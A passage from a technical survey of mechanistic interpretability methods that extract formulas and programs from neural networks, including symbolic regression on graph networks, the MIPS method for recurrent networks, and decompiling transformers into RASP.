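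AI Feynman, which Udrescu and Tegmark published in 2020, relies on brute force. If formulas contain only operators, integers and variables, there are finitely many up to any given length, and a computer can try them all. AI Feynman first shrinks the problem with dimensional analysis, which rules out formulas whose units don't match, and with tests for symmetry. If the output depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference, for instance, one variable can replace two. The weakness is real-valued constants, because there are infinitely many of them to try. Cranmer and colleagues found that AI Feynman could not fit the constants their problems needed. It has since produced formulas that contain some. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), which applies it to the orbit of Mars, lists

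r = (0.0274 sin λ + 0.0555 cos λ + 0.6639)^(−1.0007)

where r is the distance from the Sun and λ is the planet's angular position. An exact ellipse would have an exponent of −1.

Symbolic regression is also one step in larger methods, including MIPS and the Discrete Transformer of *Weights to Code* (2026).

### Why fit parts of a network

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators, so fitting a formula to a whole network is usually hopeless. Cranmer and colleagues explain how splitting the problem helps. Suppose that 100 inputs determine a quantity z through

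z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))

and that finding either f or g alone would mean trying a billion formulas. Someone who has only the inputs and z must try every combination of the two, or 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ formulas. But suppose we train a network with one component in the place of g and another in the place of f. We can then record the inputs and outputs of each component and run two separate searches, which takes 2 × 10⁹ formulas.

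As a check, Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on simulated data for six particles. The formula it found for the acceleration of particle 2 fitted poorly and did not contain particle 2's own position.

### A graph network that learns forces

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which represents data as objects and links between them. Here the objects are particles, each with a position, a velocity, a mass and a charge. The network predicts the acceleration of particle i as follows:

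1. For every other particle j, an edge function φᵉ takes the properties of i and j and outputs a vector, called a message.
2. The network adds up all the messages sent to i.
3. A node function φᵛ takes the properties of i and the summed message, and outputs the acceleration.

Both functions are feed-forward networks with two hidden layers of 300 units. The arrangement resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces from all the other particles add up to a net force, and dividing by the mass gives the acceleration. However, training compares only the predicted accelerations with the true ones, so it does not require the messages to be forces.

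The simulations contained four or eight particles in two or three dimensions. There were six kinds of force: springs, damped springs, attraction proportional to 1/r, attraction proportional to 1/r², electric charges, and a force that switches off at distances below 2. Cranmer and colleagues trained the network in four ways, which differ in how much room the messages have. They then compared the largest message components with the true forces and ran PySR on the largest one. They report results for four of the forces in both two and three dimensions, which makes eight cases:

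| Training | Messages | Fit to true forces (R²) | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 components | 0.000 to 0.036 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | as many components as there are dimensions | 0.947 to 1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 | 100 components, with a penalty on their size | at least 0.977 in six cases, below 0.005 for charges | 6 of 8 |
| KL | 100 noisy components, with a penalty on information | 0.185 to 0.883 | 4 of 8 |

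R² is 1 if a message component is exactly a weighted sum of the components of the true force, and 0 if no weighted sum helps to predict it. The L1 penalty adds 0.01 times the sum of the message components' absolute values to the error that training minimizes. Components that contribute little to accuracy therefore shrink towards zero. In the KL version, the network samples each component from a distribution, and the penalty grows as that distribution departs from a standard normal distribution.

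Predictive accuracy would not have revealed these differences between the networks' messages, only some of which contained anything that a short formula could describe. On springs in two dimensions, the test errors were 0.047 for the standard network, 0.046 for the bottleneck and 0.045 for L1.

### Why the messages are forces

Cranmer and colleagues give an argument for why small messages should turn into forces. Suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass for now, so that acceleration equals net force. If particle i has properties v and receives messages e₁ and e₂ from two neighbours that exert forces f₁ and f₂, then

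f₁ + f₂ = φᵛ(v, e₁ + e₂)

The network must also be right when only one of the neighbours is present, so f₁ = φᵛ(v, e₁) and f₂ = φᵛ(v, e₂). Substituting these gives

φᵛ(v, e₁) + φᵛ(v, e₂) = φᵛ(v, e₁ + e₂)

So φᵛ is linear in the message. If a message has as many components as the force, we can normally invert φᵛ, so each message must be a linear transformation of the true force. With 100 components, φᵛ can't be inverted, and messages can vary without changing the resulting force. This probably explains why the standard network's largest components did not look like forces. The argument assumes perfect prediction, which no real network achieves, so the evidence that it holds in practice is the R² column above.

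A linear transformation mixes the directions. For springs in two dimensions, Eureqa returned this formula for the largest message component of the L1 network:

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

This is approximately (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The horizontal and vertical parts of the true force are proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r), so the message component is a weighted sum of the two, with weights 0.60 and 1.36. The weights are accidents of training with no physical meaning, but the factor 1 − 1/r is the spring law. Eureqa also recovered the force that switches off, including the switch at a distance of 2.

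Cranmer and colleagues avoided the mixing of directions by using a second kind of network, which predicts the system's energy and derives the motion from it. Energy is a single number, so each pair of particles contributes only one number. For charges, the search found 0.0019q₁q₂/r, which is the correct form for the energy of two charges, plus terms that don't depend on position and so don't affect the motion.

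### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much more matter than average surrounds a halo, given the masses, positions and velocities of the halos nearby. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. After training with the L1 penalty, only one of the 100 message components still varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on φᵉ and φᵛ gave

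δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = the sum over neighbours j of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where δᵢ is the excess density, the M's are masses, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos and the C's are constants. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so the influence of a neighbour hardly changes up to a certain distance and then drops off very steeply. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, which simply adds up the mass within a fixed radius.

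To test how well the formula generalizes, they removed the 20% of halos with the highest excess density (δ above 1) and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search found the same form.

| | Average error on training halos | Average error on the removed halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar data but much more accurate on the densest halos. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) found something similar with *SymTorch*, a software package that runs PySR on any component of a network. They trained a network on one trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The formulas they extracted had about twice the network's error on a later stretch of that trajectory but were substantially more accurate on average over 200 new trajectories.

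A formula that predicts better than the network is useful to a scientist who wants a law. But where its predictions are better, they must differ from the network's, so the formula doesn't accurately describe the network there. Part of the improvement may also come from the data rather than the network, since Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants to the training halos after the search.

### What the result depends on

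Cranmer and colleagues designed the network around the physics. It adds up contributions from pairs, as forces do, and it learns from accelerations, which are forces divided by mass. The search also received Δx, Δy and r as inputs, so it didn't have to build them from coordinates. Under these conditions, by the argument about linearity, an accurate network with small messages is nearly guaranteed to contain the forces. The experiment is strong evidence that the method can find an unknown law of this type, but it provides little evidence about what a network without this structure would learn.

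Even with this structure, the two functions can split the calculation in different ways. The formula in the first table contains m₂ but not m₁, the mass of the particle that receives the message. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiments in two dimensions and noticed the same omission. They point out that φᵉ could compute forces, which φᵛ would then divide by m₁, or it could compute accelerations directly, leaving φᵛ with almost nothing to compute. Both give the same predictions. Under 1/r or 1/r² attraction, a particle's acceleration does not depend on its own mass, so the missing m₁ suggests that φᵉ computed accelerations in these networks.

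The results also varied between training runs when the messages had no hard limit on their size. With KL training in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues recovered the 1/r law but not the 1/r² law, and Tan and colleagues found the reverse. The bottleneck worked in every case in both studies.

A formula that fits φᵉ well describes what the network passes from one component to the next, which is a step towards a mechanistic match. Within φᵉ, the match is only behavioural. The formula divides by r², but the two layers of 300 units might approximate that division in many different ways.

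The method works on real observations. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. It then applied symbolic regression to the component that computes interactions and obtained a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of coordinates. Unlike the graph network, the transformer lacked this built-in physics, did not receive the masses, and had no component reserved for pairs of bodies. It predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

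This transformer outputs positions, so Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force, using about 9,000 simulated systems of two bodies. They then ran PySR on the forces it predicted for other systems, with the two masses and the distance as variables. They repeated this for five random samples of 1,000 predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the search returned five different formulas, including

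F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. To check that the search could succeed, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR then recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But they fitted the formulas to the transformer's outputs after training it further on a new task, not to its internal vectors. All five samples came from one network that computes one function, so five conflicting formulas can't all describe it. More likely, no short formula in these variables fits the predictions, and PySR returned the closest formula it found for each sample. The experiment is good evidence that the predicted forces don't follow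 Newton's law, but it doesn't show how the transformer predicts orbits, which it may do without using forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest one way this could work. An orbit is an ellipse, so a network can fit an ellipse to the positions so far and continue along the curve, as Kepler might have done. They trained small transformers on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions were available. They then used linear probes to look for various quantities in the internal vectors:

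| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one, and a transformer restricted to two positions represented the force almost exactly. With 100 positions, the shape of the ellipse was easier to recover, and long-range predictions were better. Liu and colleagues also examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had trained. It represented each coordinate with one of 7,000 separate tokens, and the positions were only partly recoverable from its token vectors, with an R² of about 0.86. Representing positions this poorly would make it hard for the network to compute distances, and therefore forces.

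As with any probe, the network may not use the information the probe detects. Liu and colleagues did not extract a formula, and they acknowledge that researchers must know in advance what to probe for. Symbolic regression doesn't require this, but it needs a suitable component to fit and sensible variables for the formula.

Fitting formulas to a language model's answers raises the same problem as fitting them to predicted forces. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to multiply three-digit numbers, and then fitted a formula to its answers. The correct formula, x₀x₁, was on the trade-off curve, but the scoring rule preferred

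x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

Tan and colleagues take the extra term as a sign of systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. It could equally be an accident of fitting a few wrong answers, and it is not evidence that the model computes a sine.

### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues have also fitted formulas inside a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It has 28 layers, each with a feed-forward part that has 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs. That is far too many variables for symbolic regression, so they first compressed the data with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They kept 32 directions for the inputs and 8 for the outputs, then ran PySR on 6,000 examples to find a formula for each output direction. They replaced the feed-forward part of the layer with these formulas.

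They measured the damage by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The original model scored 10.79 on a set of Wikipedia text. Tan and colleagues replaced the layers one after another, starting with those where replacement did the least harm. They also tried deleting the feed-forward parts altogether, and keeping them but compressing their inputs and outputs in the same way. The table shows how much each change added to the perplexity:

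| Layers changed | Replaced by formulas | Original layer, compressed data | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

In the first row, deleting the layer degrades performance by 0.565 and replacing it with formulas still degrades it by 0.444, so the formulas preserve only about a fifth of what the layer contributes. Compression alone does nearly the same damage as the formulas, and Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the degradation comes from compression. This holds for most layers when they are tested one at a time. The second layer is an exception, since compressing its data raised the perplexity by about 5, while the formulas raised it by almost 2,000.

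When seven or more layers were changed, the formulas did much better than the original layers running on compressed data, so they can't be close copies of those layers. Perhaps errors from earlier layers produce unusual inputs, and a short formula reacts to these less strongly than the original layer does.

Tan and colleagues present this mainly as a way to make models faster. Replacing one layer increased speed by 2.4%, and replacing seven increased it by 18.7% but raised the perplexity from 10.79 to 17.17. The formulas are less useful as explanations. The variables in the graph network were masses and distances, but here each variable is an unnamed weighted mixture of 1,536 numbers, so someone could read all eight formulas and still not know what the layer does.

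## From hidden states to Python: the MIPS method

*Opening the AI Black Box*, by Michaud, Liao and colleagues, presented MIPS ("mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis"), which combines automaton extraction with symbolic regression. MIPS trains a recurrent network on a task, sorts the network's hidden states into discrete ones, and then looks for formulas to replace the table of transitions. The result is a Python function.

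Formulas help because a table of transitions can be very large even when the rule is simple. Suppose a network reads whole numbers from 0 to 99 and outputs the sum of the last two. An automaton that stores both numbers has 10,000 states with 100 transitions each, so its table has a million entries, while a program needs only two variables and an addition.

### Searching for a small network

The network has the form

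hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ),  yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

where f and g are small feed-forward networks. Five whole numbers fix its size: the number of entries in the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS puts all 75,497,472 permitted combinations in one long list. Shallow networks come first, then those with few entries in the hidden state, then narrow ones.

MIPS starts some way down the list and trains five networks of the listed size from different random weights. The training loss for an output that is off by e is ½ log(1 + e²). MIPS tests each network on batches of 65,536 samples, and if none gets a whole batch right, it moves about 19% further down the list and tries again. After the first success, it uses binary search to look for an earlier entry that also works. The result may not be the smallest possible network, since five random starts can all fail at a size where a sixth would have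 succeeded.

A hidden state with one entry was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks that Michaud and colleagues tried. The largest had 81 entries. The size often made sense for the task. For example, to output the number from k steps earlier, the network needed k + 1 entries, which is what it takes to store the current number and the k before it.

Because the search selects for shallow networks, many of the chosen networks have an f and a g of depth one. A depth-one network has no nonlinear function, so their f is Whᵢ₋₁ + Vxᵢ + b, where b is a vector of constants.

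### Simplifying the weights

The weights of even a tiny network look random. One reason is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Write the output as G(Uhᵢ + c), and let A be any matrix that has an inverse. If we replace the hidden state h with Ah, we can compensate by changing the weights:

W′ = AWA⁻¹,  V′ = AV,  b′ = Ab,  U′ = UA⁻¹

Every A⁻¹ cancels an A, so the outputs stay the same. Training ends up at an arbitrary member of this family, and MIPS looks for a simple one. It always applies five "normalizers" in this order:

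1. **Whitening** rescales and rotates the hidden space so that the hidden states have the same spread in every direction. It is there only to make the next step numerically stable.
2. **Jordan normal form** makes W as close to diagonal as possible. Each entry of the hidden state then depends on its own previous value and at most one neighbour's. (Pairs of complex numbers need slightly larger blocks.) A network that remembers several inputs becomes a chain in which each entry passes its value to the next.
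3. **The Toeplitz step** uses the freedom that remains. Some matrices A leave W unchanged but still alter V, and MIPS picks one that makes the input enter each chain in as few places as it can.
4. **De-biasing** removes constants from the hidden state that the next update would discard anyway, and corrects the output for them.
5. **Quantization** rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

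The second step is sensitive to small changes in the weights. Consider a matrix W with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0). If δ is exactly 0, W is a chain of two entries. If δ is tiny but not 0, W has two separate eigenvalues, √δ and −√δ, and its Jordan form has no chain. Trained weights are never exactly 0, so an exact calculation would almost always miss the chain. MIPS therefore treats small values as 0, with a generous threshold of 0.7.

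The first three steps only change coordinates. Rounding can slightly change what the network computes, and so can de-biasing when MIPS treats a small number as zero. When f isn't linear, MIPS calculates W as if the nonlinear functions were absent, but the change of coordinates still preserves the network's outputs.

### Clusters and lattices

MIPS next assigns discrete values to the hidden states, which works if they form one of two patterns. The first, which may appear on tasks with bits, is a set of tight clusters. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states from a network that adds binary numbers, and the points fell into four clusters, enough for two bits. Representing b bits takes 2ᵇ clusters. The clusters aren't labeled with the bits they stand for, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 4! = 24 assignments for two bits and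 8! = 40,320 for three.

On tasks with integers, the hidden states may form a lattice, a regular grid that can be stretched and slanted. Each hidden state then has the form h = Ak + b, where k is a list of integers. MIPS has to recover k from the hidden states, even though many lattice points are missing because not every combination of integers occurs in the data.

In one dimension, the method uses the greatest common divisor. Take the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7:

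1. The distances between pairs of points are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0, some of which occur twice.
2. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two distances. Dividing 4.5 by 3.0 leaves 1.5, and dividing 3.0 by 1.5 leaves nothing, so the answer is 1.5. The other distances are multiples of 1.5 too, so this is the spacing.
3. Dividing 1.7 by 1.5 leaves an offset of 0.2.
4. The points are therefore 1.5 × 1 + 0.2, 1.5 × 2 + 0.2, 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 and 1.5 × 5 + 0.2, and the integers are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The point for 3 never occurred.

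Real hidden states are noisy. If two distances come out as 3.02 and 1.49, dividing the first by the second leaves a remainder of 0.04, and continuing gives a spacing of 0.01. That lattice fits the points perfectly but is uninformative. MIPS instead stops when the remainder falls below a threshold. It tries many thresholds and keeps the lattice with the shortest description, where both large integers and poor fits add to the length.

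In two dimensions, areas take the place of distances. Any two vectors between lattice points span a parallelogram whose area is a whole multiple of the area of one lattice cell. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 0) form parallelograms of area 3 and 2 with the vector (0, 1). Subtracting (2, 0) from (3, 1) gives (1, 1), which forms a parallelogram of area 1 with (0, 1). This is the area of one cell, so (1, 1) and (0, 1) generate every point of the grid. MIPS then shortens the vectors where it can, here by replacing (1, 1) with (1, 0).

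When f is linear, MIPS can compute the lattice from the weights. Raising the current input by 1 moves the hidden state by V, and raising the previous input by 1 moves it by WV. In a network that sums the last two numbers, earlier inputs have almost no effect, so V and WV generate the lattice.

The resulting integers are never unique. The points in the one-dimensional example also fit an offset of 1.7 with the integers 0, 1, 3 and 4, or the same integers in reverse order. This affects the program for a running total, which starts its variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable. The number 884 has nothing to do with addition and is probably the largest total in the sample MIPS used to build the lattice.

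*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* suggests why hidden states cluster. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network with 100 units to report parity on all strings of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for every string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge and continued until only finitely many remained, and the network became accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

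They explain the merging of hidden states by continuity. If two strings have similar hidden states and need the same output, and the network already gives the right output for one of them, then moving the other's state closer reduces the error, because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state. In their experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and the two states in every pair required the same outputs for all continuations. However, equivalent states of short strings may never merge, so the clusters can outnumber the states the task needs.

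### Formulas and the extracted adder

Once every hidden state has a label made of bits or integers, f and g become lookup tables. MIPS searches for a formula for each column.

For bits, MIPS can always write out the rows of the truth table in which the output is 1 and join them with "or". If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a formula in terms of their sum and keeps whichever is shorter. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it uses the brute-force search from AI Feynman, with operations such as addition, multiplication, absolute value and remainder. The search tries all formulas of up to six symbols and accepts one only if it is exactly right on 100 data points. If nothing fits, MIPS inserts a placeholder and still produces a program, but the program is incorrect.

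It then puts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the input. This is the program it extracted for binary addition, condensed and with comments added:

```python
def add(s, t):
    a, b = 0, 0        # a: output bit, b: carry bit
    ys = []
    for i in range(10):
        c, d = s[i], t[i]
        a, b = (b ^ c ^ d), (b + c + d > 1)
        ys.append(a)
    return ys
```

The inputs are two binary numbers with the smallest digit first. The lookup table behind the program has 16 rows, one for each combination of four hidden states and four pairs of input bits. Here is the program adding 3 and 6, which are 1100 and 0110 in this order:

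| Digit | Carry in | Input bits | Output bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1001, or 9. This is the ripple-carry method that people use on paper, and Michaud and colleagues proved the program correct for all ten-digit inputs. The training data contained only the two numbers and their sum, but the network learned to store the carry as one of the two bits in its hidden state.

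Some of the programs are less clear. One task multiplies pairs of bits and reports whether the running total is odd. The short rule is to flip the stored bit when both inputs are 1. The result depends on which of the three bits (the stored bit and the two inputs) are 1, so MIPS could not use their sum and returned four cases joined by "or".

### The benchmark

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into a new list. A task counted as solved only if the program was 100% accurate. MIPS solved 32. The published table lists which part of MIPS was responsible for each task, and the results differ greatly by part:

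| Method | Tasks | Solved | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 18 | 17 | Sum of the last five numbers | Motion in a magnetic field |
| Boolean formula | 15 | 10 | Binary addition | Parity of the last four bits |
| Brute-force search | 27 | 5 | Running total modulo 3 | Running total modulo 4 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 | None | Recognizing palindromes |

More than half of the successes are linear tasks, and 12 of those 17 require either the sum of the last few numbers or the number from a fixed number of steps back. A linear network that solves such a task is already almost a program, and MIPS only has to find coordinates in which its weights are integers. The extracted programs can still be informative. One task simulates an object under gravity, adding the input minus 1 to the velocity at each step and then adding the velocity to the position. The extracted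 program's two variables equal 72 minus the velocity and 513 plus the position, so it represents both physical quantities even though the network was trained only on positions.

MIPS did poorly on nonlinear integer tasks. Adding two numbers in base 3 requires the remainder of digit + digit + carry after division by 3. That formula has seven symbols (three variables, two plus signs, a 3 and a remainder operation), one more than the search allows. But formula length doesn't explain every failure. MIPS solved a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4, although the two formulas are the same length. The network for modulo 3 stored its total in a single number, while those for modulo 4 to 7 used two to four numbers and the one for modulo 8 used 67. Perhaps these larger hidden states didn't form a lattice that MIPS could recognize.

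For comparison, Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, which solved 30:

| | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo | Not solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by MIPS | 19 | 13 |
| Not solved by MIPS | 11 | 19 |

GPT-4 Turbo saw one input list of ten numbers with its output list and had three attempts to write a correct program, while the networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 examples each. Luck also seems to have affected the results, since GPT-4 Turbo found the rule for sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not for sums of the last two or three.

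The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as that model's shutdown date and recommends a much newer one in its place, so the 13 tasks are not evidence of what language models can't do today. Michaud and colleagues wanted to show that programs could be extracted automatically, and that this could be done without learning from code written by people. They never claimed that MIPS was better at programming than GPT-4 Turbo.

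### Noisy tables and continuous values

Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways MIPS fails. One is a lookup table with a few wrong entries. This happened on a task whose output is the absolute value of the current number minus that of the previous one. The hidden states lay close to a lattice, but noise and nonlinearity pushed some to the wrong integer. A person could guess the rule from the table, but the brute-force search accepts only exact formulas, so a single wrong entry among its data points can make it reject the right one. PySR would handle such errors better because it doesn't require an exact fit. Michaud and colleagues instead suggest extracting the formula from inputs with a smaller range.

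The other failure occurs when a network stores information in continuous values. Three tasks require finding the most frequent number so far, and MIPS failed on all of them. The network that chose between 0 and 1 had a hidden state with only one entry. A network can solve this task by letting that entry drift up or down as the numbers arrive, without settling into clusters or evenly spaced points. MIPS then has nothing to convert into bits or integers. *Weights to Code* notes that the method does not directly apply to floating-point data for the same reason, and proposes a transformer that keeps real-valued variables.

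These two explanations don't cover every failure. MIPS also failed on a task whose output alternates between 1 and 0 regardless of the input, although the network had learned the task with zero error.

### What a perfect score measures

MIPS scores its programs on whether they perform the task correctly, not on whether they match the network. Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that the networks had failed to learn, so a correct program and its network nearly always agree on the test data because both are right. If a network had learned a wrong rule, a program that faithfully reproduced it would count as a failure, and one that happened to correct it would count as a success. The benchmark therefore can't show whether MIPS would reveal an error like the one Weiss and colleagues found in their email network, which accepted addresses without an @.

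A perfect score also doesn't determine the program, since infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, as *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) notes. MIPS narrows the choice by using the hidden states, which a method based only on inputs and outputs can't do. Each variable in the program comes from a position in the hidden space, and the changes of coordinates are known, so one could trace it back to the original network. But MIPS is also biased toward short formulas, and the score doesn't show what came from the network and what came from that bias. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets a stricter standard by requiring a close match at every step as well as in the outputs.

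The network for bitwise "and" has a single hidden unit, and both f and g are linear. No linear function computes "and" exactly. The closest is half the sum of the two bits minus ¼, which gives −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 when the sum is 0, 1 and 2. These round to the correct answers, 0, 0 and 1. Each output is off by 0.25, so the training error would be ½ log(1 + 0.25²) = 0.0303, which is the error Michaud and colleagues report. The network almost certainly computes this linear approximation, and rounding its outputs gives the correct answers.

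The extracted program instead has two state bits and a formula with six cases joined by "or". Working through the cases shows that one of the four states stands for a sum of 0, one for a sum of 2, and two for a sum of 1. The two states for a sum of 1 differ only in whether the previous pair of bits was 0 and 0, which has no effect on any output. MIPS may have split one cluster in two because it needs the number of clusters to be a power of two. Omlin and Giles's final step, which merges equivalent states, would have removed the duplicate. So the program's states reflect the three sums inside the network, but nothing in its formula shows that the network adds.

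MIPS trains its own networks rather than starting from one that someone already has and wants to understand. It selects for small networks, minimizing depth first, which favours linear solutions wherever rounding makes them good enough. A larger network trained on the same task might use a different algorithm, and the benchmark doesn't test whether MIPS could extract it.

### Two programs from one network

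Michaud and colleagues printed two programs that they extracted from a network trained to sum the last five numbers, one with the normalizers and one without. The caption in the preprint is garbled and calls both of them the top one. According to the published version, the tangled program is the one without normalizers, and the tidy one is the one with them. Both have five variables and update them after reading each input x:

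| Variable | Update without normalizers | What the variable then holds | Update with normalizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −b + c + 190 | 198 − x₂ − x₃ | x |
| b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 11 | a |
| c | b − e + 8 | x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 3 | b |
| d | −b + e − x + 472 | 483 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) | c |
| e | a + b − e − 187 | x₂ + x₅ | d |
| Output | 483 − d | | a + b + c + d + e |

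Here x₁ is the most recent input and x₅ is the oldest of the five. The tidy program is a queue: each number moves along one place per step, and the output is the sum of all five numbers. For the tangled program, the third column is not obvious from the code and has to be found by solving the equations. The solution shows that the output, 483 − d, is exactly the sum of the last five inputs.

Both programs store the same information. We can recover every input from the tangled variables (for example, x₁ = 480 − c − d and x₂ = b + d − 472), and the conversion uses only whole numbers in both directions. The tangled program therefore uses a correct lattice, but with awkward basis vectors.

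Intervening on single variables would not show which program this network follows. Suppose the last five inputs were all 0, and we raise the tangled variable e by 1 while holding the other four fixed. The stored inputs now look as if x₅ were 1 and x₄ were −1. If the next input is 0, x₅ drops out of the sum and the tangled program outputs −1. In the network, the same change moves the hidden state along one direction. Because f and g are both linear, the network's output would also fall to −1, apart from rounding errors.

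But each variable in the tidy program also corresponds to a direction in the hidden space, and moving along that direction changes the output as the program predicts. Both programs would pass an interchange test, each with its own set of directions. The tidy one is much easier to read, but nothing in the network shows that it is the truer description.

The preprint's appendix, which lists all the successful programs, gives a tangled version for this task too. Its starting values differ slightly from those in the figure and correspond to an input history in which x₅ is 1 and the other inputs are 0. That 1 drops out before the first output, so testing the program's outputs could not detect it.

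## Rewriting ordinary transformers as RASP programs

Automata and Python loops suit recurrent networks, which work through a string symbol by symbol. A transformer handles all positions in parallel, and its number of layers limits how many steps it can take. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), a programming language with the same limits. People wrote RASP programs by hand to work out what transformers can compute or to build transformers that run them. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start with a transformer trained in the ordinary way and rewrite it as a RASP program.

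### The language

Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position. Two of them come with the input: `tokens` holds the symbols and `indices` holds the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The language has three main operations:

- An **element-wise operation** applies the same function at every position, as a feed-forward layer does.
- **Select** compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "has the same token".
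- **Aggregate** goes through the positions and, for each one, averages a variable over the positions that select marked for it.

Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head. This program computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "a":

```
prevs  = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_a = aggregate(prevs, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
```

On the string "aba" it works as follows:

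| Position | Marked positions | Values there | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (b) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 (a) | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 |

Changing the selection condition gives other programs. If each position i selects position (length − 1 − i) and aggregates the tokens, the program reverses the string. But RASP has no loop that runs longer on longer inputs, so the parity loop from the first section can't be translated directly.

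### From program to weights

Tracr is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation separately. An element-wise operation becomes a feed-forward block, and a select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
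4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

For a program like the one above, which computes the fraction of "x" tokens so far, the compiled transformer has a stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input. One holds a variable that is 1 wherever the token is "x", which the first feed-forward layer computes. The last holds the answer, which the second attention layer computes by averaging that variable. The network also contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer that do nothing, because the two kinds of layer have to alternate.

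Someone who knows the layout of a network compiled by Tracr can read the program directly from its weights, and other researchers have trained neural networks to do this. Ordinarily trained transformers are harder to read because variables share directions in the residual stream, several heads may each do part of one job, and the networks include layer norms, which Tracr leaves out.

### The layer norm condition

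Huang and colleagues want to follow each contribution to the residual stream separately. Most of a transformer allows this, because components add their outputs to the stream and read from it by matrix multiplication. A layer norm gets in the way. Before a component reads a vector x from the stream, a transformer of the GPT-2 type computes

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β

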